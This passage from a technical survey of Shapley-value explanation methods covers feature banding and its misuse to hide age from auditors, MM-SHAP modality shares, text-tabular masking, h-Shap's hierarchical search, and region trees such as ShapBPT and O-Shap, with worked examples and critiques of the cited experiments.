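Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. If a model adds one point to an applicant's score for each year of age, the 30-year-old gets −10 points for age, because the average age is 40. Grouping everyone below 50 into one band and representing each band by its median age changes the four ages to 40, 40, 50 and 40, with an average of 42.5. The same applicant then gets −2.5 points for age. The same model also scores this applicant 10 points higher, because it now receives an age of 40 instead of 30.

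Patel proves a general version for Kernel SHAP. If $q$ replaces each age with its band's representative, $f$ is the model, $x$ the person and $B$ the background data, then

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \mathrm{SHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B)).$$

Kernel SHAP copies the person's values into the background rows, and rounding the ages before or after this step gives the same result. Adding bands in front of an unchanged model is therefore the same as explaining that model with the ages of the person and the background people rounded. But if an engineer one-hot encodes the bands, age becomes several players, and the problem of the previous examples returns.

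Hwang and colleagues measured the effect with XGBoost classifiers on two datasets of American census data from Virginia. One has 46,144 people and 8 features, and the models predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features, and the models predict whether someone has public health insurance. In the first set of experiments, the researchers recoded a feature and trained a new model each time. In the second, they kept the model and recoded only the explainer's input.

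On the income data, banding moved age up to 20 places in the importance ranking. When age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. In one example, dividing age into 12 bands of equal width moved it from first to fifth, even though the model was unchanged. Age generally regained importance with more bands.

A feature cannot move 20 places in a list of eight, so the ranking must count one-hot columns separately. This exaggerates the result, because age can fall four places when four columns that all encode occupation move above it. The experiments with new models also mix two effects, because a model that receives only coarse ages has less information, so a lower value for age may be correct.

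For race, the researchers merged White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another, which brought the importance of race close to zero on the insurance data. Under this coding, replacing a White person's race with a Black person's has no effect, so the value for race cannot show whether a model treats the two differently.

Hwang and colleagues then turned this into an attack. In their scenario, a vendor wants to hide a model's use of age from an auditor, who receives the model and the preprocessed data. An optimisation program tries 300 sets of band boundaries to find the one that pushes age furthest down the ranking. Fidelity, the share of people for whom the values in the explanation still add up to the model's original decision, must be at least as high as with bands of equal width. It was at least 88.6% in the attacks on age and 98% in those on race.

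At 88.6% fidelity, the explanation contradicts the decision for about one person in nine, which an auditor with the original decisions could notice. The paper also describes the attack inconsistently. The experimental set-up keeps the original model, but in the formal description the model is trained on recoded data. Only an attack on an unchanged model shows that recoding can conceal what that model does.

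Patel's experiment holds more things constant. It uses one random forest, 120 people from an older census dataset, and 3, 5 or 10 age bands of equal width or equal population. Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, so its values vary slightly between runs. Banding changed age's value by a median of 2.4 to 59 times this noise, depending on the bands. Yet the model's decision changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. Even with three equal-width bands, age's rank moved by a median of 1.5 places.

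The two studies use different data and models, and Patel did not search for harmful bands. But the way they count players probably explains part of the gap, because Patel ranks 12 whole features. Banding would hardly matter to someone who reads only the top three features, but it would materially change the number for how much age contributed to a decision.

Banding is legitimate, and a model trained on bands needs an explanation in terms of bands. Recoding is objectionable when it is done only for the explanation. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence and recommend that audits cover data engineering as well as models. The auditor should ask for the raw data and the full pipeline, compute Shapley values for the raw features, and check that the explained prediction is the one the applicant received. Patel also recommends reporting how much the values change when the explainer is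 rerun on the same data, which takes only a few more runs.

### Image patches and words

Models that read an image together with a text raise the question of how much each contributes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, answer it by summing Shapley values. The players are text tokens (words or pieces of words) and square patches of the image. Masking replaces a token with a neutral mask symbol and paints a patch black. If $\phi_j$ is the flat Shapley value of player $j$, the text's share is

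$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|},$$

and the image's share is the remainder. The absolute values count a patch that lowers the output as use of the image, just like one that raises it.

The text determines the number of tokens, but researchers have to choose the number of patches. Parcalabescu and Frank divide the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer, which gives most images in their data 16 patches. Their later study of models that generate text, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), uses 36 because the prompts are longer. They justify the rule as a way to divide credit fairly between text and image.

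Finer patches can change the text's reported share even if the model has no interactions. Suppose the text adds 4 points to the output, the left half of the image adds 5, and the right half subtracts 3. With the whole image as one patch, the image's value is 2, and the text's share is 4/(4 + 2) = 67%. With two patches, the image's absolute values add up to 8, and the text's share falls to 4/(4 + 8) = 33%. If both halves had raised the output, splitting the image would not have changed the text's share.

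Interactions cause a second effect. In a game where every token and patch is necessary, all players get equal values, as before, so the share depends only on how many there are. For a text of 16 tokens:

| Number of patches | 4 | 9 | 16 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text's share | 80% | 64% | 50% | 31% |

The best argument for using equal numbers of tokens and patches is that a fully joint effect then splits evenly between text and image, as if each were a single player. But this rule doesn't address effects that cancel, and it makes a share near 50% hard to interpret, because the equal numbers alone can produce it.

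Sampling error also favors the input with more players. For about 40 players, MM-SHAP samples only 81 coalitions. Errors in signed values average out over a dataset, but taking absolute values turns every error on a player with no influence into a positive contribution. Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that the errors average out therefore applies only to signed values. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, each player with no influence adds about $0.8\sigma$ on average, however many images the dataset has.

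Comparisons between models on the same images and texts are more reliable, because the players are roughly the same. On an image-caption benchmark, the text's average share was 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such models generally favour text or images, and these results suggest that it depends on the model. The later study found that text contributed more than the image in all four text-generating models, but comparing its results with the earlier ones is less reliable because both the prompts and the patches had changed.

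### Averages and whole modalities as players

Video makes the imbalance in player numbers worse, because a clip may have 180 frames and a question only 20 words. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) therefore reports two scores for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The first is the MM-SHAP share, computed with frames and whole words as players and the question and the answer options as separate kinds of input. The second divides each kind's total by its number of players before computing the shares.

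The choice can reverse the result. For the model FrozenBiLM on a dataset of first-person videos, the shares are:

| | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Share of the averages | 31% | 46% | 23% |

The answer options are the most important input by the first score and the least important by the second.

Neither of Pollard and Wray's scores is independent of the length of each input in general, although they present both that way. In the game where everything is necessary, all players have equal values, so the averages give each kind of input the same share for any number of frames. If instead the video and a 20-word question each add one point, and each point is split equally among that input's frames or words, the totals correctly give the video half, but the averages give it 10% with 180 frames and 50% with 20. An analyst can infer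 from a large gap between the two scores that the number of players matters, but not which score to believe.

The direct remedy is to make each modality (kind of input) a single player. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does this for models that classify an image and a text together. It measures the output with both original inputs, with each one replaced in turn, and with both replaced. It finds the replacements by searching for alternative inputs. The image and text each get a score for the change they cause alone, and a separate joint score covers the rest of the change. In the game where everything is necessary, both single scores are 0 and the joint score is 1, so the result no longer depends on the patches. It still depends on the replacements, and it doesn't identify which part of the image mattered.

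Other recent methods keep the parts. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates an interaction between each patch and each text token, which shows where image and text work together. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) applies the share of summed absolute values to audio-visual speech recognition and treats 50% as the threshold between audio and visual dominance. That threshold is meaningful only if the choice of audio and video segments has not itself affected the result.

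*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear approximation to the model's outputs for masked inputs, with all parts of one modality in a group. It corrects the penalty on each group for the group's size, but a modality's score still depends on patch size because it is the square root of the summed squared coefficients. If a model's response to an image totals one point, spread evenly over the patches, the score is 0.5 with 4 patches and 0.25 with 16, before any effect of the penalty. LEMON's advantage is speed, since it needs 35 to 67 times fewer model runs than the strong multimodal methods Qin and colleagues compare it with.

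### Table rows written as text

Language models can also read a table if someone writes each row as a sentence of column names and values. This format turns one number into several tokens, and the column names and punctuation become players too. Burton and Al Moubayed (2023), in *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, give the example of a 98-minute film. SHAP's text tool can mask the 9 and leave the model with an 8-minute film. The tool also builds its feature tree from neighbouring tokens, so one group may contain the end of one table cell and the start of the next.

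The practice is understandable because a single language model can use all the data, and the existing text tool works without new code. Burton and Al Moubayed keep that kind of model but mask the row before turning it into text. Each table cell is one player, and masking it replaces its value with one from the background data. Words in free text remain separate players. The feature tree has one branch for the table and one for the text, and features within the table are grouped by correlation.

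Because of this first split, the text's total in a completed nested Owen calculation does not depend on how many words the text has. The total comes from only four coalitions: nothing, the table alone, the text alone, and both. Fulop supports grouping by data type for a different reason, which is that SHAP's usual clustering by correlation may mix the types.

Burton and Al Moubayed compared the old and new masking on four language models and nine datasets, using 100 cases from each dataset, though they left out some models that performed poorly. For the same models, the two methods' feature rankings had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also retrained one model four times on job advertisements and tested how hard it was to tell the explanations apart. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the new masking scored 0.853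 and the old 0.659. The higher score is a good sign for the new masking, but it comes from one dataset and one type of model, and stable explanations can still be wrong.

Burton, Farrell and colleagues later applied the method to veterinary records, which combine clinicians' notes with structured data (*Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals*). *TabSHAP* (2026) also treats each column name and its value as one unit, but deletes the whole unit instead of replacing the value. Deletion avoids turning an age of 50 into an age of 0 and needs no background data. But its attributions measure how the model responds to a missing field, whereas Burton and Al Moubayed's measure how it responds to a different value in that field.

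## Searching an image by quarters: h-Shap

h-Shap, short for Hierarchical Shap, starts with four large image patches and subdivides only the ones that matter, whereas MM-SHAP fixes its patches before the first model run. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) introduced h-Shap in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*. They designed it for classifiers that detect one thing, such as a sick cell in a blood smear, and it shows where in the image that thing is.

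### Three rounds on an 8×8 image

h-Shap cuts the image into quarters and treats each quarter as a player. Four players have only 16 coalitions, so it can run the model on all of them and calculate exact Shapley values. For absent quarters it pastes in the average of the training images. It then discards every quarter whose value is not above a relevance tolerance $\tau$, cuts the others into quarters again, and continues until the squares reach a minimum size $s$.

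Take an image of 8×8 cells and a classifier that returns 1 if it can see the cell in row 3, column 6, and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0$ and single cells as the minimum size, the search takes three rounds:

| Round | Players | Player with value 1 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | four 4×4 quarters | upper right | 16 |
| 2 | four 2×2 blocks in that quarter | lower left | 16 |
| 3 | four cells in that block | upper right | 16 |

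The other players get 0 in every round. The total is 48 runs. Reusing results reduces this to 44, because each later round repeats two coalitions, the fully masked image and the kept square on its own. A flat calculation with 64 cells involves $2^{64}$ coalitions, and PartitionExplainer needs 2,732 runs to complete a balanced tree over the same cells.

### Why it is safe to discard a quarter

Throwing a quarter away is safe only if nothing in it could matter later. Teneggi and colleagues take their assumption from multiple instance learning, a type of problem in which a collection is positive if at least one item in it is positive. For any set $C$ of visible pixels,

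$$f(x_C) = 1 \iff C \text{ contains at least one relevant pixel},$$

and otherwise the output is 0. One infected cell makes a blood smear positive, and a second changes nothing.

If $m$ of the four quarters contain something relevant, each of those $m$ quarters gets a Shapley value of $1/m$ and the rest get 0. A relevant quarter therefore gets at least 1/4, so any fixed tolerance below 1/4 won't discard it.

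The paper also gives a looser version of the assumption, in which an image is positive exactly when some subset of its pixels is positive on its own. This version does not make the search safe, because the subset could be the whole image. It therefore allows a classifier that gives a positive result only when all four quarters are present.

Under the strict assumption, the $k$ relevant pixels are interchangeable, so each has a flat Shapley value of $1/k$, and all other pixels get 0. h-Shap produces the same map if it searches down to single pixels with $\tau = 0$. It collects the pixels of all the squares it has kept into a set $L$ and gives each pixel in $L$ a value of $1/|L|$.

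With larger minimum squares, $L$ also contains irrelevant pixels. Teneggi and colleagues measure the effect by the cosine similarity between h-Shap's map and the flat values, which is 1 if the two are proportional. They prove that it is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}},\; \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right\},$$

where $s$ is the number of pixels in a minimum square and $n$ the number in the image. If the search in the 8×8 example stopped at 2×2 blocks, the similarity would be exactly 1/2. For squares 64 pixels wide, the first term guarantees only 1/64, which is next to nothing. The actual similarity is the square root of the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant, so it would be about 0.71 if half of them were.

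The number of runs is at most

$$2^{\gamma}\, k \log_{\gamma} n,$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of parts in each split and $k$ now counts the minimum squares that the search keeps. For the single cell this gives $16 \times 1 \times 3 = 48$. The bound is loose when many cells are relevant. An 8×8 image has only 21 squares to split, so the search never takes more than 336 runs.

Teneggi and colleagues also derive a recursive formula for the expected number of splits when every pixel has the same independent probability of being relevant. If that probability is 1/64 per cell, the 8×8 image needs 2.87 splits on average, or about 46 runs.

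### A new game in every quarter

h-Shap masks everything outside the quarter and starts a new game inside it, whereas PartitionExplainer also splits each group with its sibling present. h-Shap's approach resembles setting PartitionExplainer's `fixed_context` to 0, but without the correction that makes the credit add up.

Suppose that three cells are relevant. A and B lie in the same 2×2 block, and C is in another quarter. The methods give:

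| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Nested Owen value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| h-Shap, scores from the last round | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| h-Shap, final map | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the first round, the two relevant quarters get 1/2 each. The Owen recursion divides each 1/2 among the cells in that quarter. h-Shap instead starts a new game inside each of these quarters and divides the model's output for that quarter alone, which is 1 in both cases, so the scores from the last round add up to 2.

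The final map avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and weighting all kept pixels equally. In this game that is an advantage over the Owen recursion, which gives C twice as much credit as A because of C's place in the tree. But the final map always adds up to 1, even if masking the whole image lowers the model's output by only 0.6. It also cannot show that one region matters more than another, and because h-Shap discards negative values, it cannot show that a region counts against the classification.

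Teneggi and colleagues also offer a version of h-Shap with a relative tolerance, and the separate games cause a problem for it. This version pools the scores of all squares at the same level and keeps the squares that score at or above a chosen percentile, which is the 70th in their experiments. Suppose three quarters of a blood smear have two infected blocks each and the fourth has four. The infected blocks score 1/2 in the first three quarters and 1/4 in the fourth. The 70th percentile of the 16 scores is 1/2, so h-Shap drops all four blocks in the most heavily infected quarter. The proofs don't cover this version because they assume a fixed tolerance of 0.

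### Crosses, malaria and traffic lights

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks in which the position of the object is known:

| Task | Image size in pixels | Model's accuracy | Images explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cross among coloured shapes? | 100×120 | over 99% | 300 with one cross, 300 with six |
| Is there a trophozoite (a stage of the malaria parasite) in a blood smear? | 1200×1600 | about 94% | 107 |
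| Is there a green traffic light in a street scene? | 960×1280 | about 93% | 300 |

They compared h-Shap with PartitionExplainer, LIME, and two SHAP tools for neural networks, GradientExplainer and DeepExplainer. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object) and recall (the share of the object's pixels that are highlighted). According to the paper, h-Shap cut the run time by almost two orders of magnitude compared with the other Shapley methods and raised the F1 score by more than one order of magnitude. h-Shap was as accurate with one cross as with six, while the other methods were less accurate with one.

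A second test measured how the model's output fell as the highest-scoring pixels were masked. With h-Shap's scores, the output either fell fastest or ended lowest. In an example with crosses, masking by h-Shap's scores removed mostly crosses, while masking by the other methods' scores also removed other shapes.

The speed advantage is convincing, because it follows from the number of runs. The gap in F1 scores is harder to interpret. F1 requires a yes or no for every pixel. This is what h-Shap produces, but the other methods return graded scores, which need a cut-off. In the detailed comparison with PartitionExplainer, the cut-off was one millionth, so a pixel with almost no credit counted as highlighted. PartitionExplainer spreads the credit of an unsplit region over all its pixels, so a cut-off this low penalises it heavily. A higher cut-off, chosen separately for each method, would have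 been a fairer test. All three tasks also fit h-Shap's assumption well.

### An object on the border

The search fails when the evidence is spread across several quarters and no single quarter is enough. Suppose the object in the 8×8 image is a 2×2 square in the centre, with one cell in each quarter, and the classifier recognises it only when all four cells are visible. Let the minimum size be a 2×2 block.

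In the first round, the classifier returns 1 only for the coalition of all four quarters, so each quarter scores 1/4. With a tolerance of 0.3, the search stops after 16 runs with an empty map. With a tolerance of 0, it keeps all four quarters, then examines each one with the other three masked. The classifier returns 0 every time, so every block scores 0, and the search ends after 80 runs, also with an empty map.

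The relative tolerance fails in the opposite way. The paper's pseudo-code keeps blocks whose scores equal the percentile, so when every score is 0, it keeps every block and highlights the whole image. With a real model, which blocks remain would depend on small random differences between the scores.

A completed Owen recursion finds the object on the same grid. It also evaluates each part with the others present, and it assigns 1/4 to each of the four cells.

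The same thing happens inside an object if the minimum size is too small. In the workshop version of the paper, Teneggi and colleagues map an infected blood cell using minimum squares 80, 20 and 5 pixels wide. h-Shap still finds the cell when the squares are somewhat smaller than it, but at 5 pixels the map breaks down because the model can't recognise a cell from such a small patch. They suggest trying ever smaller sizes until this happens, which adds no runs because the search passes through the larger squares anyway. This is sensible, but someone has to notice that the map has broken down.

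### Shifting the grid

If we move the grid one cell right and one cell down, wrapping it around at the edges, the object in the centre falls inside a single 2×2 block. The first round now gives one quarter a value of 1, the second gives the block containing the object a value of 1, and h-Shap locates the object exactly in 32 runs.

Shifting the 8×8 grid gives 16 different positions. With $\tau = 0$, the search finds nothing in seven of them, exactly the object in four, and the object with some background in five. Averaging the 16 maps gives each cell of the object five times the weight of a cell directly beside it, so the average shows the object clearly even though nearly half of the searches missed it.

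Teneggi and colleagues call the border problem minor and suggest solving it with this kind of averaging, known as cycle spinning. A later version of the software includes it as "cycle h-Shap". The example in the code's documentation, Sulam Group's *h-Shap*, combines four shift distances with eight directions. One distance is zero, so eight of the 32 searches use the same grid.

The first published use was in *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required* (2022), where Teneggi, Yi and Sulam looked for bleeds, which often have irregular shapes, in brain CT images of 512×512 pixels. They used minimum squares 64 pixels wide and averaged 36 searches, one for each combination of three shift distances and twelve directions. Each search takes three rounds, or 48 runs of the model, to reach a single square, so all 36 take up to 1,728 runs for a bleed that fits in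 one square. Cycle spinning therefore cancels much of the speed h-Shap gains by discarding quarters.

Their study also applies h-Shap to whole scans, which contain about 35 images each. The players are sets of images, and h-Shap splits the scan in half repeatedly until it reaches single images. One of their two models accepts any number of images, so h-Shap can leave images out instead of masking them, and no replacement has to be chosen. In a scan with $r$ images, they select those with a value of at least $1/r$. This detected bleeding about as well as selecting images by the model's own attention weights, which indicate how strongly each image influences the result.

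They tested how well h-Shap locates the bleeding within an image, comparing it with Grad-CAM, a fast method that uses the network's gradients to highlight regions. They measured F1 scores against radiologists' annotations on 1,162 images from one dataset and 130 from another. Neither method was consistently better across the datasets and types of bleeding. This result is much more modest than the tenfold gains in the first paper, although that paper compared h-Shap with a different method.

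### Classifiers with graded outputs

Rashid and colleagues considered h-Shap for their comparison of image explainers but left it out. In a technical appendix, they acknowledge that it converges faster than the Owen recursion, but object that it "treats binary-valued games only", so its task is not comparable with that of the other methods.

This is correct about the guarantees, but the algorithm runs on any numerical output, and the networks in Teneggi and colleagues' experiments return graded scores, not just 0 and 1. Their paper also suggests handling several classes by explaining each one against all the others. This does not answer the objection, however, because the final map still gives all highlighted pixels the same weight. Graded outputs also make discarding quarters riskier, because opposite effects inside a quarter can cancel out, like those of rooms and bedrooms in the California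 example, and h-Shap then discards the quarter without dividing it further.

Rashid and colleagues add that h-Shap would benefit from regions that follow the colours and shapes in the picture. Teneggi and colleagues had chosen quarters only for simplicity and had already named such partitions as future work. An object that forms one region of the tree could no longer fall on a border. Rashid and colleagues would also split each region in two instead of four, so each game would have only four coalitions. With a balanced tree, the bound for one relevant cell among 64 would fall from 48 runs to 24.

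## ImageNet photographs: region trees that follow the picture

h-Shap's quarters can cut an object apart, but a tree that follows the outlines in a photograph can keep the object in one branch. SHAP's PartitionExplainer halves images into rectangles, without regard to their content. Rashid and colleagues' ShapBPT merges neighbouring regions of similar colour, and Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, start from the edges in the picture. All three methods use nested Owen values. Most of the tests use photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, or from ImageNet-S50, a subset with 50 categories and an exact outline of each object.

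### Rectangles

SHAP builds its image tree by halving the picture across its longer side, then halving each piece the same way, down to single pixels. SHAP's notebook *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* applies this tree to ResNet50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In a picture of an egret, the highlighted rectangles cover the neck, and SHAP's developers conclude that the neck is why the model chooses "American egret" over crane, heron or flamingo.

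The notebook explains the photograph with 100 model runs and then with 5,000. The explainer concentrates its runs on the branches of the tree with the largest effects and reaches finer detail there. If it divided them evenly, 100 runs would complete three levels of the tree, giving eight rectangles of 56×112 pixels in a 224×224 image, and 5,000 would complete six levels, giving squares 28 pixels wide. The second explanation also uses blurring instead of inpainting, which fills hidden areas from their surroundings, so the number of runs may not be the only reason the two maps differ.

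Small objects take many runs to find in this tree. The number of splits doubles with each level, so isolating one region at depth $d$ takes $2^d - 1$ splits, or $2(2^d - 1)$ runs. A region eight levels down takes 510 runs, and one ten levels down takes 2,046. An egret's neck may also cross several rectangles. Reaching the object in one fewer cut roughly halves the number of runs, which is Rashid and colleagues' main reason for using a different tree.

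### Merging similar neighbours

ShapBPT uses a binary partition tree, an older structure from image processing. Every pixel starts as its own region. The program then repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance,

$$\mathrm{dist}(T_i, T_j) = C^2 \cdot A \cdot \sqrt{P},$$

where $A$ and $P$ are the area and perimeter of the region that the merger would create. For $C^2$, take the highest minus the lowest value of red, green and blue in that region, square the three differences and add them.

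Suppose merging two white patches of an egret would give a region with a range of 10 in each colour, so that $C^2 = 300$. Merging one of them with green reeds would give ranges of 150, 60 and 120, so that $C^2 = 40{,}500$. If the areas and perimeters are equal, the distance to the reeds is 135 times as large, so the white patches merge first. The area term makes large regions merge later, which keeps the tree roughly balanced, and the perimeter term favours compact shapes.

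Colour is only a rough guide to objects, so the tree may merge an egret's black legs with dark water before merging them with its white body. But the tree doesn't depend on the model and can be built without running it.

The method then splits regions from the top down within a budget, as PartitionExplainer does. Rashid and colleagues give two different orders for the splitting. In the main text, the program always splits the region with the largest total value, which would leave regions that count against the class until last. In the pseudo-code, it orders branches by weight alone, so it works through the tree level by level regardless of the size of the effects.

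### Faster, or a different game?

The choice of tree can change a map for two reasons. With a limited budget, one tree may reach the object sooner than another. Different trees also define different games, so their values may differ even after every split has been made.

One of Rashid and colleagues' tests isolates the first effect. They replace the network with a function that measures how much of the object is visible:

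$$v(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|},$$

where $G$ is the set of pixels on the object. Each of these pixels adds $1/|G|$ to every coalition, and all other pixels add nothing. Without interactions, every completed tree gives the same values, so any difference comes from the budget.

If a tree separates the egret from the background at the first split, two runs are enough for a perfect map. If the first rectangular cut instead goes through the middle of the bird, each half of the image gets half the credit, and the map is uniform after two runs.

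Rashid and colleagues ran this test on 574 ImageNet-S50 photographs with budgets from 100 to 2,000 runs. The rectangles needed a much larger budget to match ShapBPT's scores. This is clear evidence that ShapBPT finds outlined objects faster, but the size of the advantage depends on the default recursion. That recursion repeats splits in different contexts to detect interactions, which this function doesn't have. With 1,000 runs, the recursion completes only five levels, which gives 32 regions. PartitionExplainer's `fixed_context` option would give exact totals for about 500 regions with the same number of runs. At that resolution, rectangles would follow the object much more closely.

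A real network has interactions, so the second effect matters too. Suppose the network returns 0.9 for "egret" only if the head, the neck and the surrounding water are all visible, and 0 otherwise. A rectangular cut might separate the neck from the head and water, while a colour-based tree would keep the head and neck together. As with location in the California example, the part that the first cut isolates gets half of the credit. The bird's head and neck together therefore get 0.675 with the completed rectangular tree and 0.45 with the colour-based one, compared with 0.60 under flat Shapley values.

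The tree that outlines the bird better gives it less credit, and a larger budget would not change that. When the interactions are different, keeping the bird together can raise its credit, as it did for the substitutes in the three-feature game.

Different trees also produce different masked pictures. When a region tree hides the egret, it leaves an egret-shaped grey hole. A network that relies on outlines may still respond to the hole, in which case the bird gets too little credit. Rectangular masks reveal less of the shape but add straight edges that were not in the photograph.

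Rashid and colleagues did not repeat the convergence test with a real network, so we don't know how much of ShapBPT's advantage there comes from speed. Analysts can check this for their own model because the software offers both trees. According to ShapBPT's *Theory and intuition*, `method="AA"` selects the rectangles. If the two trees' maps converge as the budget grows, the difference came from the budget, but if they settle on different values, the trees are dividing interactions differently.

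### ShapBPT on networks

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with rectangular splits, LIME and several gradient-based methods on the following tasks:

| Task | Model | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ResNet50 | 574 |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | Swin vision transformer | 621 |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ViT-Base16 vision transformer | 593 |
| Objects in everyday scenes (MS-COCO) | YOLO11s | 274 |
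| Brown hair and glasses in portraits (CelebA) | convolutional network | 400 |
| Defects in hazelnuts (MVTec) | anomaly detector | 280 |

Two of their four measures average the model's output as pixels are revealed or removed in order of their values, highest first. A good map scores high when pixels are revealed and low when they are removed. The other two measures use intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the highlighted area and the object divided by the number in either. The highlighted area depends on a cut-off; Max-IoU takes the best one, and AU-IoU averages over all of them. AU-IoU also depends on the object's size. A perfect map scores about 0.51 if the object fills 30% of the picture, but only about 0.17 if it fills 5%.

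ShapBPT had the best average scores across the experiments, and with only 100 runs it beat most of the other methods. The results were closer on ResNet50, where the rectangles did slightly better than ShapBPT when pixels were revealed and worse when pixels were removed, while GradCAM achieved similar overlap with the objects. On the Swin transformer, ShapBPT led on all four measures.

The significance tests add little to this. Rashid and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether all methods have the same mean score. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show that ShapBPT is better than any particular alternative.

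The hazelnut test also resembles the linear one. The anomaly detector reconstructs a picture and maps the error at each pixel. The contribution function is the mean squared error on this map. If masking changes each pixel's error separately, as the description suggests, there are no interactions. ShapBPT's large lead on this task would then come entirely from reaching the defect sooner.

To find out which parts of the merging distance matter, they removed one term at a time, using ResNet50, 100 photographs and a budget of 100 runs:

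| Distance | Change in AU-IoU | Change in max-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Without perimeter | −2.65% | −3.78% |
| Without colour | −12.61% | −24.40% |

They kept the area term throughout because the trees become unbalanced without it. The colour result is the best evidence that following the picture matters, since the model, the masking and the budget stayed the same. But it covers only overlap with the objects at a small budget.

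Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students with a technical background in machine learning to rank four unlabelled maps by how much they helped in understanding the prediction. Each student ranked the maps for four pictures: a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, GradCAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. Pairwise tests gave $p = 0.00008$ against the rectangles, 0.079 against GradCAM and 0.092 against LIME, so only the first difference is significant at the 5% level. The students said they liked the crisp maps with little noise, but they had no way to check whether those maps were correct.

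### When the model relies on the background

Overlap with an object's outline measures whether a map highlights what a person would call the object, which may not be what the model uses. If a model classifies speedboats mainly by the water around them, a correct map highlights the water and gets a low IoU, while an incorrect map that highlights the boat gets a high one.

Rashid and colleagues accept that the evidence a model uses can differ from the object, but argue that this creates no bias because all methods face the same conditions. But the comparison is biased if some methods tend to highlight whole objects regardless of what the model uses. A tree built from colour boundaries plausibly has this tendency, especially at low budgets, when it spreads credit evenly over large regions.

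In the paper's results for the Swin transformer, every method except ShapBPT gave considerable credit to the background, which the paper describes as confusion. But these methods work in quite different ways and still agree, so the network may really have used the background. ShapBPT's lead on the two response measures counts in its favour, since those measures don't require the object to matter. They still depend on the choice of masking, though, and a grey patch may itself affect the network. A stronger test would use a model trained to rely on a known background cue, so that the correct map is known in advance.

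### O-Shap's edge-based regions

O-Shap first applies Canny edge detection, which finds places where brightness changes sharply. The program thickens the edges until they enclose regions, and these form the lowest level above the pixels. It then merges adjacent regions that get similar scores from the model. The difference between two regions is

$$w_{ij} = |f(G_i) - f(G_j)|,$$

where $f(G_i)$ is the model's score when only region $G_i$ is visible. The result is usually a tree of four or five levels. Groups can have more than two parts, so the program uses the ordinary Shapley weights at each level.

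Zhou and colleagues report these results for ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50:

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU with the object | 0.2780 | 0.2248 | 0.3375 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.5659 | 0.4779 | 0.5692 |
| Bounding box | 0.6149 | 0.4937 | 0.4707 |
| F1 | 0.4017 | 0.4109 | 0.4172 |
| AUC | 0.5588 | 0.5734 | 0.5867 |

O-Shap has a negligible lead in the pointing game, which measures how much of the credit falls on the object, but its IoU is clearly higher than SHAP's. SHAP scores much higher on the bounding box, the smallest rectangle around the object. That rectangle includes background, so a map that follows the object's outline closely may not fill it. This could explain part of O-Shap's lower score, but it doesn't make the lower score an advantage.

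The table doesn't show what the tree contributes, because its SHAP column represents the version without a tree. Zhou and colleagues compare O-Shap with rectangular and SLIC-based trees only using example pictures. They also list a measure of how the prediction changes when pixels are altered, but give no results for it.

O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per image, compared with 3.65 for SHAP and 0.48 for h-Shap. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a balanced tree requires between the square and the cube of the number of pixels in model runs. For a 224×224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, even the square is about 2.5 billion runs, too many to complete in 2.52 seconds. The program must therefore stop splitting the image before it reaches single pixels, or approximate the values.

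### Does the tree have to be consistent?

Zhou and colleagues argue that Owen values can mislead unless the tree satisfies a consistency condition, the positive $\mathcal{T}$-property. This condition requires that if the model recognises a class in a region, it also recognises that class in every larger region of the tree that contains it. For example, a model that recognises a dog from its face should also recognise it from the whole head.

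The condition comes from *Deep Hierarchical Semantic Segmentation* (2022), where it applies to the labels of a single pixel. A pixel labelled "dog" must also be labelled "animal", because dogs are animals. Nested regions don't have to follow a rule like this. Adding more of the picture can lower the score for "dog", and this may be how the model actually behaves. Owen values are well defined for any tree, so a violation of the condition doesn't make them invalid.

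To prove that rectangles can violate the condition, Zhou and colleagues point out that a larger rectangle may add clutter to a dog's face. The same can happen with any regions. Their proof that O-Shap avoids it assumes that a merged region scores the average of its parts:

$$f(G_j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} f(G_{i_t}).$$

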